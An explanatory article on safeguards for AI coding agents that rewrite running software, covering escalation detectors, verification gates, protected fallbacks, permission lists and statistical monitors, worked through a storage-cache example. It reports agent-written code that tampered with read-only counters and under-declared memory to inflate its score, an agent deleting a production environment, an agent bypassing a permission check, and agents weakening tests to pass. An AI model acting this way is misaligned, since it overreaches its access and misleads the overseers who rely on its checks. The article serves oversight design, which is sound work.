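# Escalation detectors and verified fallbacks as safeguards for AI changes to running software

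## What the three safeguards are and why running software needs them

An AI coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that can read and edit existing code, run tests and release the result. Some companies now let these agents change running software, meaning software that people or other programs depend on while the change is made. Three safeguards limit the harm a bad change can do. An *escalation detector* is a component that moves a matter to a higher level, either from adjusting settings to rewriting code or from the AI to a person. A *verification procedure* is the full set of checks that a new version must pass before and during its release. A *verified fallback* is a checked version of the software, outside the AI's authority, that is ready to take over.

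Suppose a storage service answers 2,000 requests a second, keeping some objects in fast memory, the cache, and fetching the rest from slower disks. The cache is nearly always full, so adding an object usually means removing another, and code called the eviction routine chooses which. Engineers wrote the current routine with three settings. The first determines whether it removes the object that has gone unused for longest (least recently used, or LRU) or the one with the fewest uses (least frequently used, or LFU). The second sets the maximum size of an object in the cache, and the third sets the minimum time an object stays there. An AI agent may replace the routine's code, but the engineers keep their own version ready to run.

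AI changes to running software are worth allowing because no cache eviction routine suits all traffic. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 eviction algorithms on 106 recordings of real storage traffic, and none was best on even half of them. The best algorithm also changed with cache size. An engineer can write a routine for one customer's traffic, but can hardly write one for every customer and rewrite it each time the traffic changes.

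### Deciding inside the software and changing the software

Machine learning has worked inside running systems for years. For example, a neural network can choose which object to evict at every eviction. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, uses the term *occupancy* for a model carrying out a decision in this way. *Revision authority* is permission to change how a system makes a decision. A learned eviction model has none, since it doesn't change the software around it and engineers install, retrain and replace it. The agent in the storage service has revision authority but not occupancy, because it writes the eviction code, which is then compiled and handles the traffic without the agent.

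The difference affects performance and upkeep as well as control. A cache has nanoseconds to pick an object, and even a small neural network can take longer than the operation it is meant to improve. Tan adds that learned models degrade when traffic moves away from their training data, handle rare slow cases badly, need a pipeline to maintain them, and require people who know both machine learning and systems. He argues, without measurements, that code written in advance by an agent avoids all of these problems. But code that an agent wrote for last month's traffic can also go stale. Rewriting it takes little effort, but the system needs a way to detect when a rewrite is due.

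### What can go wrong in service

In the storage service, a fault that affects one request in a million occurs about every eight minutes. The service also holds data, so a bad version can cause damage that remains after the version is replaced.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3 per cent six months earlier. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) points out that the count includes previews, which agents produce in bulk, so it shows who starts a change but is little guide to live traffic. The essay also cites a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, in which 94 per cent rated AI-generated code better than human code at review and 78 per cent reported more production incidents traceable to it. As paddo concedes, the survey did not track individual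 changes from review to failure, so it cannot show that the code caused the rise.

An incident at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, shows why permissions matter. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, carry out changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes this account, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company attributed the outage to "user error". In a statement that TechTarget printed, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, a fault it said any developer tool or manual action could have produced. It also made peer review mandatory for production access. The two accounts differ on how much the AI mattered, but in both, the tool had more access than it should have had.

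Better models may not remove the need for checks, because faulty code can still score well. Dwivedula and colleagues had a Claude Code agent write eviction code for a cache simulator in ten separate runs. The best result beat first-in-first-out eviction by between 0.2 and 23 per cent, depending on the traffic. Four of the ten routines altered internal counters that were supposed to be read-only. One contained a double-free bug, which releases the same piece of memory twice, and the tests never triggered it. In a second experiment, a program generated and scored routines in rounds. Several of these, including the top scorer, declared 16 bytes of bookkeeping per object but used up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more objects than the cache could hold, which inflated the hit rate (the share of requests that the cache can answer). These were small experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which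 newer models have overtaken, so the error rates may have fallen since. The inflated score is a more lasting concern, because choosing the winner on score alone would have selected a routine that broke the rules.

### Tan's levels

Tan sorts a system's decisions by when they become fixed. Purpose stands above four levels inside the software.

| Level | What it settles | In the storage service |
|---|---|---|
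| Purpose (L0) | What the system is for, which workloads matter, what "correct" means | Customers get back exactly what they stored, and quickly |
| Design (L1) | Components, interfaces, objective, invariants | There is a cache, and the eviction routine sees each object's size, last use and number of uses |
| Implementation (L2) | The program behind a fixed interface | The code of the eviction routine |
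| Policy (L3) | One choice among those the program offers | LRU or LFU, the size limit, the minimum stay |
| Runtime (L4) | A single action | Drop this object now |

An *invariant* is a condition that must always hold, whichever version is running. One invariant here is that evicting an object from the cache never deletes the stored copy.

Each level creates the choices for the level below it. The design determines which programs are possible, the program determines which settings exist, and the settings determine what happens at each eviction. Decisions at higher levels matter more and happen less often. A design decision may take months and shapes everything after it, while evictions happen constantly and each one matters very little. Tan therefore has the AI work at the implementation and policy levels, where there is time to think, and leaves the runtime level to compiled code.

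*Tuning* means changing settings that the current code already offers. All the behaviours these settings can produce make up the code's *policy family*, which can be very small. *WAKMan* (2026) describes a cache manager for vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users. The manager chooses between two eviction rules, LRU and the newer S3-FIFO. Every few minutes, it simulates both rules on the latest traffic and switches to the one that would have produced more cache hits. If neither rule suits the traffic, it still picks the better of the two.

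*Rewriting* means replacing the code behind an interface that stays the same. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, a system that works this way. A fixed queue holds the cached objects, a short function scores each one, and the cache removes the object with the lowest score. A language model writes only the scoring function. In each search, it wrote 500 versions over 20 rounds, using the two best so far as examples for the next round. Eight searches were run, each on a different traffic recording, and every winner matched or beat all 14 standard algorithms on its own recording.

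Adding abilities goes further than either. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (Fahim, Adebayo and Ferrari, 2026) describes a system that writes a new function when a user asks for something the program cannot do, tests it, and loads it without a restart. It succeeded in 51 of 55 runs across 11 small tasks. On Tan's scale this looks closer to a design change, because the program can now do something new. The same holds on a smaller scale in the storage service, where an agent that wants its routine to see which customer owns each object needs a new interface, which is outside the scope of rewriting.

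The line between tuning and rewriting is partly a convention, as Tan acknowledges. For example, a size limit is a setting if it is in a configuration file, but code if it is compiled into the program. He considers this useful because designers can turn whatever changes fastest into settings, which are easy to revise. But it also lets someone who wants lighter checks relabel code as configuration.

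### Grades of authority and the required safeguards

Tan grades a system by the highest level that an AI may revise on its own. In a self-tuning system (S3), the AI changes settings. In a self-rewriting system (S2), it also replaces implementations, and in a self-architecting system (S1), which he considers aspirational, it changes the design. Each grade takes the number of its level, so a lower number means more authority. The runtime level has no grade because an eviction is over as soon as it happens, leaving nothing to revise.

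Self-tuning can fail through *saturation*, the state in which no setting in the policy family performs well enough any more. Suppose that a nightly job in the storage service begins to read millions of small objects once each, while the objects that customers want change from day to day. LRU lets the job's objects push out the popular ones, and LFU keeps yesterday's popular objects too long. The size limit doesn't keep out the job's small objects, and a longer minimum stay makes the problem worse. A tuner doesn't detect saturation, because it only compares the available settings with each other, and one of them is always the best.

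For this reason, Tan requires a self-rewriting system to have an escalation detector, which turns evidence of saturation into a *regeneration trigger*, the signal that tuning no longer suffices and the code should be rewritten. If a person or a schedule starts the rewrite instead, he calls the system weakly self-rewriting. PolicySmith is weakly self-rewriting because its designers assume that the trigger comes from elsewhere. He thinks most of the value in coping with changing traffic comes from automating the trigger, because agents can already write the code.

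He also requires every rewrite to pass a verification procedure and the system to retain a verified fallback that is not AI. He calls self-rewriting without verification "an incident generator". His full definition of an AI-native system also requires the AI to control what makes each decision (a rule, a model or an agent) from the implementation level down, while people keep control of the purpose, the objective and the invariants. The storage agent lacks this wider control, so with a detector, checks and a fallback it would count as self-rewriting but not as AI-native. It would need the safeguards in either case.

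If the service can always fall back to the engineers' routine, a bad rewrite should leave it no worse off than that routine would. Tan requires that the switch take a bounded time and be reversible, and that neither version corrupt data the other relies on. The protection depends mostly on these conditions. An eviction routine is an easy case because it should never touch the stored copies, but a rewrite that changed how the service lays out data on disk could leave the old code unable to read it.

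The fallback also has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent edits its own harness, the code that supplies the model with tools and context, while it works. A faulty edit there can disable both the agent and the logic that would have repaired the fault. The system therefore keeps the component that activates new versions, along with the records needed for recovery, outside the editable code. By default that component checks only that the new code builds, so the basic design protects recovery much better than it protects against bad behaviour.

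### Two meanings of escalation

Tan uses "escalation" to mean moving from tuning to rewriting, which need not involve a person. In much other writing, it means asking someone with more authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as an interruption that routes a decision to a person, a more-authorized agent or an outside workflow, while the first agent waits for the answer. *Human escalation*, the form that matters most here, means handing a proposed change to a person, who approves or rejects it.

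The storage service may need both. After the nightly job appears, a detector has to determine that no setting will work and request new code. Separate rules govern whether an engineer must then approve that code.

A regeneration trigger fails when it measures the service's behavior incorrectly. If it misses saturation, the service gets slower and nobody is alerted. If it mistakes one unusual afternoon for a lasting change, the agent rewrites code that was fine and may introduce a bug. Human escalation fails when the agent is too confident to ask or reviewers have too little time or attention. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) had eight language models make predictions about matters such as hotel bookings and loan applications, then choose whether to act or ask. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, the models' choices implied more confidence than their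 accuracy justified. None of the tasks involved code, so the figure does not carry over directly, but an overconfident coding agent would fail in the same way, by not asking. Human approval can also fail when requests come too often, are too technical, or arrive after the real decision, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). At Meta, the RADAR system automates the review of low-risk changes because AI has made code easy to write while review capacity has stayed limited (*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026).

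Improving one kind of escalation does not fix the other. If a detector misses a case that needs a rewrite, it won't trigger one, so even an engineer who carefully reads every proposed change will have no rewrite to review.

They also differ in timing. If an engineer takes half an hour to reply, the service handles 3.6 million requests in the meantime. Tan recommends a verified fallback over human handovers under time pressure, based on experience with self-driving cars. Handing control back to a driver at short notice proved so awkward that it became easier to aim for a car that could reach a safe state by itself. That advice fits emergencies, but a new eviction routine can usually wait until the next day for approval, as long as the old one keeps running.

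### From proposal to release

Once the regeneration trigger fires, the agent might write a routine that weighs last use and number of uses together. That routine is a *candidate*, a new version that the AI has proposed but that has not yet been accepted. A *gate* is any single check in the verification procedure that can stop the candidate. One gate might replay last week's traffic, and another might test the invariant about stored copies. In a later step, the *canary release*, operators send the candidate a small share of live traffic, such as one per cent (20 requests a second), and compare it with the present version.

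After that, a *runtime monitor* checks the running version and determines when to switch to the fallback. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier version and making any repairs to stored data that this requires, so it covers more than the switch. Krentsel and colleagues' system can restore an agent's code, stored data and working environment independently.

All three safeguards come from earlier work. The detector extends work on self-adaptive systems. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these as having a managed system that does the work and a managing system that monitors it, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. Such systems have mostly reconfigured components that people had already written. The fallback comes from fault tolerance, in particular the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple,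 trusted one. Canaries and rollback come from staged software release, in which operators expose a new version to a few users before the rest, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

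## Setting limits on what the AI may change

Before the agent gets access to the storage service, the engineers need a written list of what it may change on its own, what it may only propose, and what it may never touch. They also have to enforce the list through the agent's access rights. If the agent's account can overwrite a file, a written rule against doing so works only as long as the agent obeys it.

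For the eviction routine, the list might look like this:

| Part of the service | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRU or LFU, the size limit and the minimum stay, within tested ranges | Change alone | Engineers have tried these values and can restore the old ones in seconds |
| The routine's code, behind the present interface | Change alone, once the candidate passes every gate | The code only chooses what leaves the cache, and the engineers' version can take over |
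| The information the routine receives, such as an object's owner | Propose | Other code has to supply it |
| The range of a setting, or the memory the routine may use | Propose | Nobody has tested the service beyond the present limits |
| Additional tests | Propose | A badly chosen test can reject good routines |
| Existing tests, pass marks and the program that runs them | Never | They determine whether the agent's own work goes live |
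| The runtime monitor and the fallback | Never | They have to work when the agent's code does not |
| The agent's permissions, and this list | Never | Control of either would let the agent lift every other limit |
| Stored objects on disk | Never | Restoring old code does not bring back a lost object |
| The speed target and the invariants | Never | They define what a good routine is |

"Never" applies to the agent only. Engineers can still change a test, and the agent can tell them that one looks wrong.

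Tan calls the part that people keep the "human-owned envelope". The AI has full authority to revise inside it and none outside it. He compares the envelope to the conditions that engineers set for a self-driving car, such as the area, the weather and the type of road.

### Sorting the hard cases

A change's place on the list depends on six questions: whether people can undo it, how many users it reaches, whether it affects stored data, whether it alters an interface, whether it alters a permission, and whether it alters the goal or an invariant. If the answers point to different limits, the strictest applies. The list covers kinds of change, so engineers may still score the risk of a single candidate change and send it to a person.

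Undoing the effects of a change can take longer than restoring the code. Suppose the cache normally answers 90 per cent of requests, leaving 200 requests a second for the disks. A bad routine that throws out the popular objects might cut that share to 10 per cent, sending 1,800 requests a second to the disks. Restoring the old routine takes seconds, but the load stays high until the cache refills. The agent should release rewrites on its own only if the disks can carry that load, or if the canary release catches such a fault early.

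What the agent learned may also remain after the switch. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check and saves the trick as a reusable skill. Removing the original code leaves the skill in place.

A settings change can affect more users than a rewrite. A new routine starts with 20 requests a second in the canary, while a new minimum stay may apply to all 2,000 requests a second at once. If the agent set the minimum stay to a whole day, the cache could fill with objects that the routine is not allowed to remove. The tested ranges are meant to prevent this.

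Eviction doesn't put stored data at risk as long as there is a copy on disk, because it never deletes that copy. Suppose the engineers later speed up writes by accepting new objects into the cache and copying them to disk a few seconds afterwards. Evicting an object during those seconds would lose a customer's data, because the cache would hold the only copy. Rewriting the eviction routine would then move from "alone" to "propose", even though the routine itself hadn't changed. The engineers therefore need to review the list whenever they change the code around the routine.

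An interface can change even when every input and output keeps its name. For example, if a new routine writes its own scores into the usage counter and a billing program reads that counter, customers get wrong bills. Some of the agent-written routines in Dwivedula and colleagues' experiment made this kind of change. Engineers should treat anything the routine shares with other code as part of the interface and block the routine from writing to it.

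Permissions are harder to judge when the agent asks only to read data. Access to each customer's request history might help it write a better routine without changing the running software. But it would also expose private data, and withdrawing access later would not undo that. The agent may ask for access, but a person should decide whether to grant it. Tan adds that someone could craft traffic to steer what the agent writes, and that a compromised agent could still deploy code. Narrower permissions reduce the damage either attack can do.

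Changes to the goal can look like technical details. For example, the hit rate can be measured by requests or by bytes. Counting bytes favours routines that keep large objects, while counting requests often favours those that keep many small ones. An agent that switched the measure would change which routine scores best without changing any eviction code. Tan also places a target such as "p999 < 2 ms" (999 of every 1,000 requests finish within two milliseconds) under purpose, which people own. An agent that misses the target should report the miss rather than change the target.

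### Protecting the checks

If the agent is allowed to edit the tests, a pass is weak evidence about the code. Suppose a candidate routine fails when the tests replay last week's traffic. The agent could improve the routine, but it could also get a pass without improving it, by lowering the pass mark or shortening the recording to leave out the nightly job. It need not intend to deceive anyone, because a failing test can look out of date.

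Tan raises the problem for self-architecting systems, in which an AI changes the design. Engineers write tests for the design's interfaces, so a new design needs new tests, and he asks who checks the checker after it has changed. He requires each redesign to come with a new verification procedure and an argument that the procedure preserves the invariants, both simple enough for a person to audit. That limits redesigns to what people can understand. He offers no method for producing the argument, and lists this as one reason such systems are not yet achievable. The storage agent is not allowed to change the design, but the same question would arise if it could write to the test files.

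Gong and colleagues propose separating the authority to approve a lasting change from the ability to propose one. In practice, the candidate change runs in isolation, some tests stay hidden from the agent, and a component outside the agent's control releases the change. They want stronger separation for changes to the checks themselves, which must be approved by an authority that the proposed change cannot modify or replace. In the storage service, the agent could submit a new test, but an engineer would add it from an account that the agent cannot use.

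Using a second AI model as a checker may not be enough. Gong and colleagues warn that two evaluators can share the same blind spots, for instance because they learned from the same data. Their paper describes two ways to detect a faulty checker, but it is a survey with recommendations, so it does not measure how much separating the evaluators helps.

One way to test a new checker is to run saved versions of the software through both the old and new checkers under identical conditions. The software hasn't changed, so any difference in the scores comes from the checker. Before accepting a new set of tests, the storage engineers could rescore the last ten routines they released.

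The other measures whether the checker favours risky candidates:

Δ = Σ p(k) r(k) − Σ q(k) r(k)

Here r(k) is the risk of candidate k, q(k) is its share among the proposals, and p(k) is its share after selection. Gong and colleagues give the example of two equally weighted proposals, one that causes harm in 10 per cent of runs and another in 30 per cent, for an average of 20 per cent. A checker that always picks the riskier one raises the figure to 30 per cent, so Δ is 10 percentage points. To calculate Δ, engineers have to keep the rejected candidates and measure their risk with a separate test, because using the checker's own scores would repeat its mistakes.

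### Choosing from a library or writing new code

Recent work on the Linux scheduler, which decides when and on which processor each program runs, offers a good comparison with the eviction routine. Since version 6.12, Linux has accepted custom schedulers written in eBPF, a restricted form of code. Before loading one, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that the code uses memory safely and always finishes.

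*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) gives the agent very little freedom. People prepare a library of scheduling policies, and the kernel checks them once, when it loads them. After that, the agent can only write a slot number, and the kernel runs the policy in that slot. Once the agent had decided, the median switch took 920 nanoseconds, whereas compiling, checking and loading new code takes seconds to minutes. To test a bad choice, the researchers selected an empty slot, and the kernel used its default method in all 60,217 calls.

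A small language model with half a billion parameters gave an invalid answer in 16 of 48 decisions, once replying "0.3" when asked to choose between 0 and 1. With a stronger prompt, three small models gave only valid numbers, but each gave the same number under high and low load, so they were right half the time. AKTS makes an invalid number harmless, but a valid number can still select the wrong policy. In the test on a realistic workload, switching completed 97 per cent as much background work as the policy built for throughput and matched the response times of the policy built for speed. But the switching relied on an oracle that had the right answer in advance, so the result is an upper limit on what an agent could achieve.

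*Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedCP, a system that gives the agent more freedom. The model can configure an existing scheduler, patch one or write a new one. New code has to pass the kernel's check, then an analysis for faults that check misses, such as starvation (a program never gets its turn), and then a trial in a small virtual machine. If the code passes all three, the verifier issues a signed token that allows a canary release, and the system reverts if performance drops. The agent can propose changes but not approve them, and it never needs full control of the machine.

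SchedCP also made writing a scheduler faster and cheaper. When Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to write a simple one without SchedCP, one attempt in three succeeded, taking 33 minutes and costing $6. With SchedCP, writing a scheduler took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45. The best-known result, a 1.79-fold speedup in compiling the Linux kernel, came from choosing and configuring existing schedulers. New code reduced delays by 20 per cent on a different set of tasks. The two results measure different things, but the kernel result suggests that an agent can improve performance a lot without writing any code. The experiments used a 2025 model and only three runs per case.

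*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has a model write most of a scheduler inside a fixed frame, where the model may fill in only four files. Two of these files define how the parts of the scheduler exchange data, and the system freezes them before the model writes the rest. The new schedulers beat the Linux default on the main measure in all 120 tested combinations of machine, main program and competing work, by 26.5 per cent on average. But each scheduler ran on the workload it was written for, so the results do not show how well it would handle changed traffic.

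A scheduler can speed up the main program by starving other programs of processor time, so MorphSched accepts a candidate from the model only if the main program meets its target and the background work keeps a required share of its normal speed. In one case, the slowest 1 per cent of requests to Redis, a database, took at least 14.1 milliseconds under the old scheduler and at least 10.9 under the new one, while the background work kept 89 per cent of its speed. The storage service could similarly set a minimum hit rate for every customer, so that a routine could not raise the average by neglecting a small customer.

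With this extra freedom, every new program must be checked. In a sample of 69 attempts, MorphSched accepted 24, 12 failed to compile or pass the kernel's check, and 33 ran but missed their performance targets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prove correctness and that production use would need longer stress tests and more safeguards. AKTS avoids this checking while the system runs, but its agent can't respond to a workload if no stored policy suits it. The policies in its library also need more than the kernel's check, because a policy that starves programs can pass that check.

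### Turning code into settings

An agent can use both approaches at different speeds. When time allows, it writes a new routine, which the engineers verify and add to a library. The agent can then select that routine within moments. The choice of routine is therefore a setting, which is what Tan suggests for whatever changes fastest.

Settings are easier to verify than new code because engineers can test them in advance. Suppose the storage service offers two eviction rules, ten size limits and ten minimum stays. Engineers can replay recorded traffic through all 200 combinations. If the agent then writes a routine that weighs how recently an item was used against how often, engineers can make that weight a setting with 11 values. Once they have tested those values, the agent can change the weight without releasing new code. The kernel-style check, the replay and the review happen once instead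 of at every change.

Each new setting multiplies the number of combinations to test, though. If the blended routine replaces both old rules, the service has 1,100 combinations. Testing each setting separately would be quicker but would miss faults that appear only when settings are combined. A high size limit and a long minimum stay might each be harmless alone but together fill the cache with large objects that the routine is not allowed to remove. Changes that are safe individually may be unsafe together, which Gong and colleagues list as an open problem for software updates generally.

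The approach also fails if a setting accepts too many possible values. A field where the agent can enter any formula is code, even in a configuration file, because nobody can test every formula beforehand.

### Agreeing changes and tests in advance

Medical device regulation already has a working scheme of this kind. Some changes to a device normally require the manufacturer to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. In slides on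 a 2024 draft for devices in general, the FDA also asks manufacturers to define the acceptance criteria in advance.

The plan resembles the list for the eviction routine. It names the permitted changes, ties them to tests, and leaves approval with someone other than the party making the change. Changes to the goal are mostly off limits too. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) says a plan should generally keep the device's intended use, with narrow exceptions. For example, manufacturers of some devices may plan to add compatibility with another device. IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, sets out the same principle in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), its guidance for medical software of all kinds.

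But the FDA expects a narrower list than a self-rewriting system needs. According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the 2024 draft limits a plan to "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A library like the one in AKTS could meet that standard, because its developers can name and test every policy. A plan that allows any eviction code that passes the tests probably could not. The storage engineers can still borrow the practices of setting the pass marks before they see a candidate and sending anything outside the list back to a person.

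The FDA is now considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, which may keep changing after release. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft guidance nor policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes, so it doesn't yet widen what a manufacturer may change under a plan.

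## Detecting that tuning no longer works

The storage agent can change settings at any time, but it should write a new routine only when no setting performs well enough. When the regeneration trigger detects a shift in performance, it retunes the settings on recent traffic and compares the best result with the level the engineers require. It requests a new routine only if that result falls short.

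Suppose the hit rate is usually 90 per cent and the engineers require at least 88 per cent. One week it drops to 84 per cent. The detector replays the last few days of traffic through all 200 combinations of settings. If the best combination reaches 89 per cent, the agent switches to it and nobody needs new code. If the best reaches only 86 per cent, the trigger fires. The engineers have to set the 88 per cent minimum in advance, because without it the detector can only rank the settings and can't determine whether the best one is good enough.

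The detector should also choose the best combination using some days of traffic and score it on others. With 200 candidates, one may do well on a particular recording by luck. If the detector scored it on that same recording, the score would be too high, and the detector could miss a case of saturation.

### Why a fall in the hit rate is not enough

A hardware fault can produce the same graph as saturation. If a server loses part of its memory, the cache holds fewer objects and the hit rate falls, even though the traffic and the routine are unchanged. An agent that responded by writing new code would be fitting the routine to the faulty server.

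Replaying the traffic in a simulator with the present settings helps to distinguish a machine fault from a change in traffic. Suppose the live hit rate is 84 per cent, but a simulator with the cache's full memory gives 90 per cent on the same traffic. Then the traffic is not the cause, and an engineer should look at the machine. If the simulator also gives 84 per cent, the traffic has probably changed. The comparison is less reliable when a fault alters the traffic itself, for instance because customers' programs retry failed requests.

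A brief spike causes a different mistake. One customer might copy a whole archive in 20 minutes, filling the cache with objects that nobody reads again. The hit rate recovers without any change, but the recording still contains the spike, and a short recording may contain little else. *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan et al., 2026) describes this problem for a system that rewrites its own scheduling code. If the window of traffic is short, the new code can fit momentary noise. A long window mixes several kinds of traffic, so the code fits their average. The operator sets the window's length. The storage service needs at least a full day to include the nightly job, and several days if the engineers want evidence that a change will last.

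### The cumulative-sum test

For the first step, engineers can use a standard method from industrial quality control, the cumulative-sum test. It adds up shortfalls, so that a small but lasting fall eventually stands out from the noise:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + target − x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the latest hit rate, the target is its normal level, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and never goes below it, so a good week cannot mask a later fall. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

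Suppose the detector takes one sample a minute, with a target hit rate of 90 per cent, a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, k = 0.5 and h = 5 points. Samples of 89.2, 88.6 and 90.1 per cent take S from 0 to 0.3, then up to 1.2, then down to 0.6. If the hit rate falls to 89 per cent and stays there, each sample adds half a point to S on average, so S reaches 5 after about ten samples.

Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for this test, gives the average number of samples before an alarm:

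(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / 2Δ²

In this formula, b is h + 1.166 and Δ is the fall minus k, with everything measured in standard deviations. For a fall of one point, Δ is 0.5 and the average delay is 10.3 samples. With no fall, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives an average of about 938 samples between false alarms. Published tables often list about half this because they are for a two-sided test, which also raises an alarm when the figure rises.

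| Threshold h | Average delay after a one-point fall | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 8.3 minutes | 338 minutes (under 6 hours) |
| 5 points | 10.3 minutes | 938 minutes (under 16 hours) |
| 8 points | 16.3 minutes | about 19,100 minutes (13 days) |

Lowering h from 5 to 4 speeds up detection by two minutes but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. Raising it to 8 delays detection by six minutes and nearly eliminates false alarms. A six-minute delay before a rewrite is acceptable, so the higher threshold suits the storage service better. If a bad routine is overloading the disks, the runtime monitor should switch to the fallback without waiting for this test.

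The value of k sets the smallest fall that the test can find quickly. With k = 0.5, a lasting fall of 0.4 points adds less than the allowance removes, so S tends to return to zero. The test can also miss a slow decline if the software keeps recalculating the target from recent samples, because the target falls along with the hit rate.

A false alarm at this stage leads only to a round of retuning, because the trigger has three more steps. But each round is another chance to pick a setting that did well by luck, so the agent should change a setting only if the replay shows a clear gain.

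### Correlated samples and continuous checking

The figures above assume that each sample is independent of the one before, which is unlikely for a hit rate. The service answers 120,000 requests a minute, so if requests were independent, chance would move the hit rate by less than 0.1 points from one minute to the next. A standard deviation of a whole point must come mostly from real changes in traffic, which tend to last more than a minute and shift several samples in the same direction.

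Suppose neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.5, samples two minutes apart 0.25, and so on. The variance of a long sum is then (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be for independent samples. By a rough calculation, false alarms are about ten times as frequent, roughly one every hour and a half at h = 5. The average delay changes much less. Engineers can correct for this by running the test on a few weeks of recorded hit rates from a healthy period and raising h until false alarms are rare enough. They can also use a separate target for each hour of the day, so the nightly job does not set off an alarm every night.

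Continuous checking also makes false alarms more likely. A conventional significance test with a 1 per cent error rate assumes that someone decides in advance when to look at the data. A person who looks every minute and stops at the first bad result will raise a false alarm far more than 1 per cent of the time. The cumulative-sum test allows for repeated looks, but it only sets the average time between false alarms, so one will still occur eventually.

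Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a method that limits the chance of any false alarm at all, however often someone looks. They apply it to functions that a program has learned from data and that are supposed to show that a machine, such as a drone, will probably stay out of unsafe states. For the hit rate, written as a fraction, the method would look like this:

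M(t) = M(t−1) × (1 + λ(target − x(t)))

M starts at 1. The monitor sets λ before each sample arrives, and keeps it small enough that M can never go negative. If the expected hit rate is at or above the target at every step, each multiplication leaves M the same or smaller on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.01, the alarm goes off at 100, and a healthy service has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever setting it off.

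The stronger guarantee makes detection slower here. With a target of 0.9, the largest λ that keeps M from going negative is 10. A lasting fall of one point then multiplies M by about 1.1 per sample, so M takes about 50 samples to reach 100, compared with 10 for the cumulative-sum test at h = 5. Cao and colleagues give their guarantee for one episode at a time, such as a single run of a robot. The storage engineers could restart the monitor every day, which would allow at most one false alarm in a hundred days on average. The main experiments leave out the cumulative-sum test, so they do not show which method would detect a real fault sooner.

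Correlation also remains a problem for this method. Its guarantee holds without independent samples, but only if the expected hit rate is at or above the target whatever has just happened. When a service's results are correlated over time, the minute after a bad one will probably be bad too, so this condition fails even if the long-run average is a healthy 90 per cent. The engineers would need to lower the target or use a forecast to adjust it every minute.

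Both tests can show only that the hit rate has fallen, not whether the cause is saturation or a failed memory module, so the replay is still necessary.

### How recent systems decide when to revise

Three systems from 2026 revise themselves repeatedly, and each starts a revision in a different way. None of them goes through all four steps.

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) revises the rules that a video player uses to choose picture quality. The player downloads a video in short pieces, each at one of six bitrates. A higher bitrate looks better but can make the video stall. ReForge keeps five existing algorithms unchanged and has a language model write a small set of rules that choose among them based on recent download speed and how much video the player has buffered. The score for each piece is its bitrate minus penalties for stalls and bitrate changes.

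ReForge revises its rules when a new network, such as 5G or Wi-Fi, arrives. It runs the current rules for 16 episodes on that network, a simulator measures how the rules and each of the five algorithms perform, and the model rewrites the rules. ReForge deploys the new rules only if they raise the average score over all networks by at least 0.01 and leave no network more than 0.01 below its best score so far. After five rounds or two rejections in a row, it stops until another network arrives.

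Starting with rules written for five sets of 3G recordings, He and Liu introduced four new networks one at a time. Over three repetitions, ReForge accepted 12 of 40 candidates, and the average score on all nine datasets rose from 1.427 to 1.794, compared with 1.664 for the best single algorithm. The main text describes no component that recognises a new network, so a person or another program would have to trigger each round of revision. The trigger also doesn't depend on whether the present rules are failing. The revisions for the first new network, a 4G one, raised the score on the 5G network from 1.433 to 3.760 before the 5G network was introduced, but ReForge still started another round when it was. In the repetition that He and Liu describe in detail, ReForge rejected every candidate in that round and in the round for the next network.

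ReForge's rules are hard to classify as either tuning or rewriting. By Tan's convention, a table of rules that a fixed program interprets counts as a setting, however much of it the model rewrites. ReForge therefore shows how to revise a flexible policy safely, but gives little evidence on how to detect when tuning within a policy family no longer helps.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the detection problem by rewriting the scheduling code continuously. Their system, Autopoiesis, manages a group of processors that run language models for users. One part serves requests using the current code. Another part receives a recording of recent conditions, has a language model write and test variations of the code, and installs a better version if it finds one. It then automatically requests a new recording and begins again, without testing whether tuning has reached saturation.

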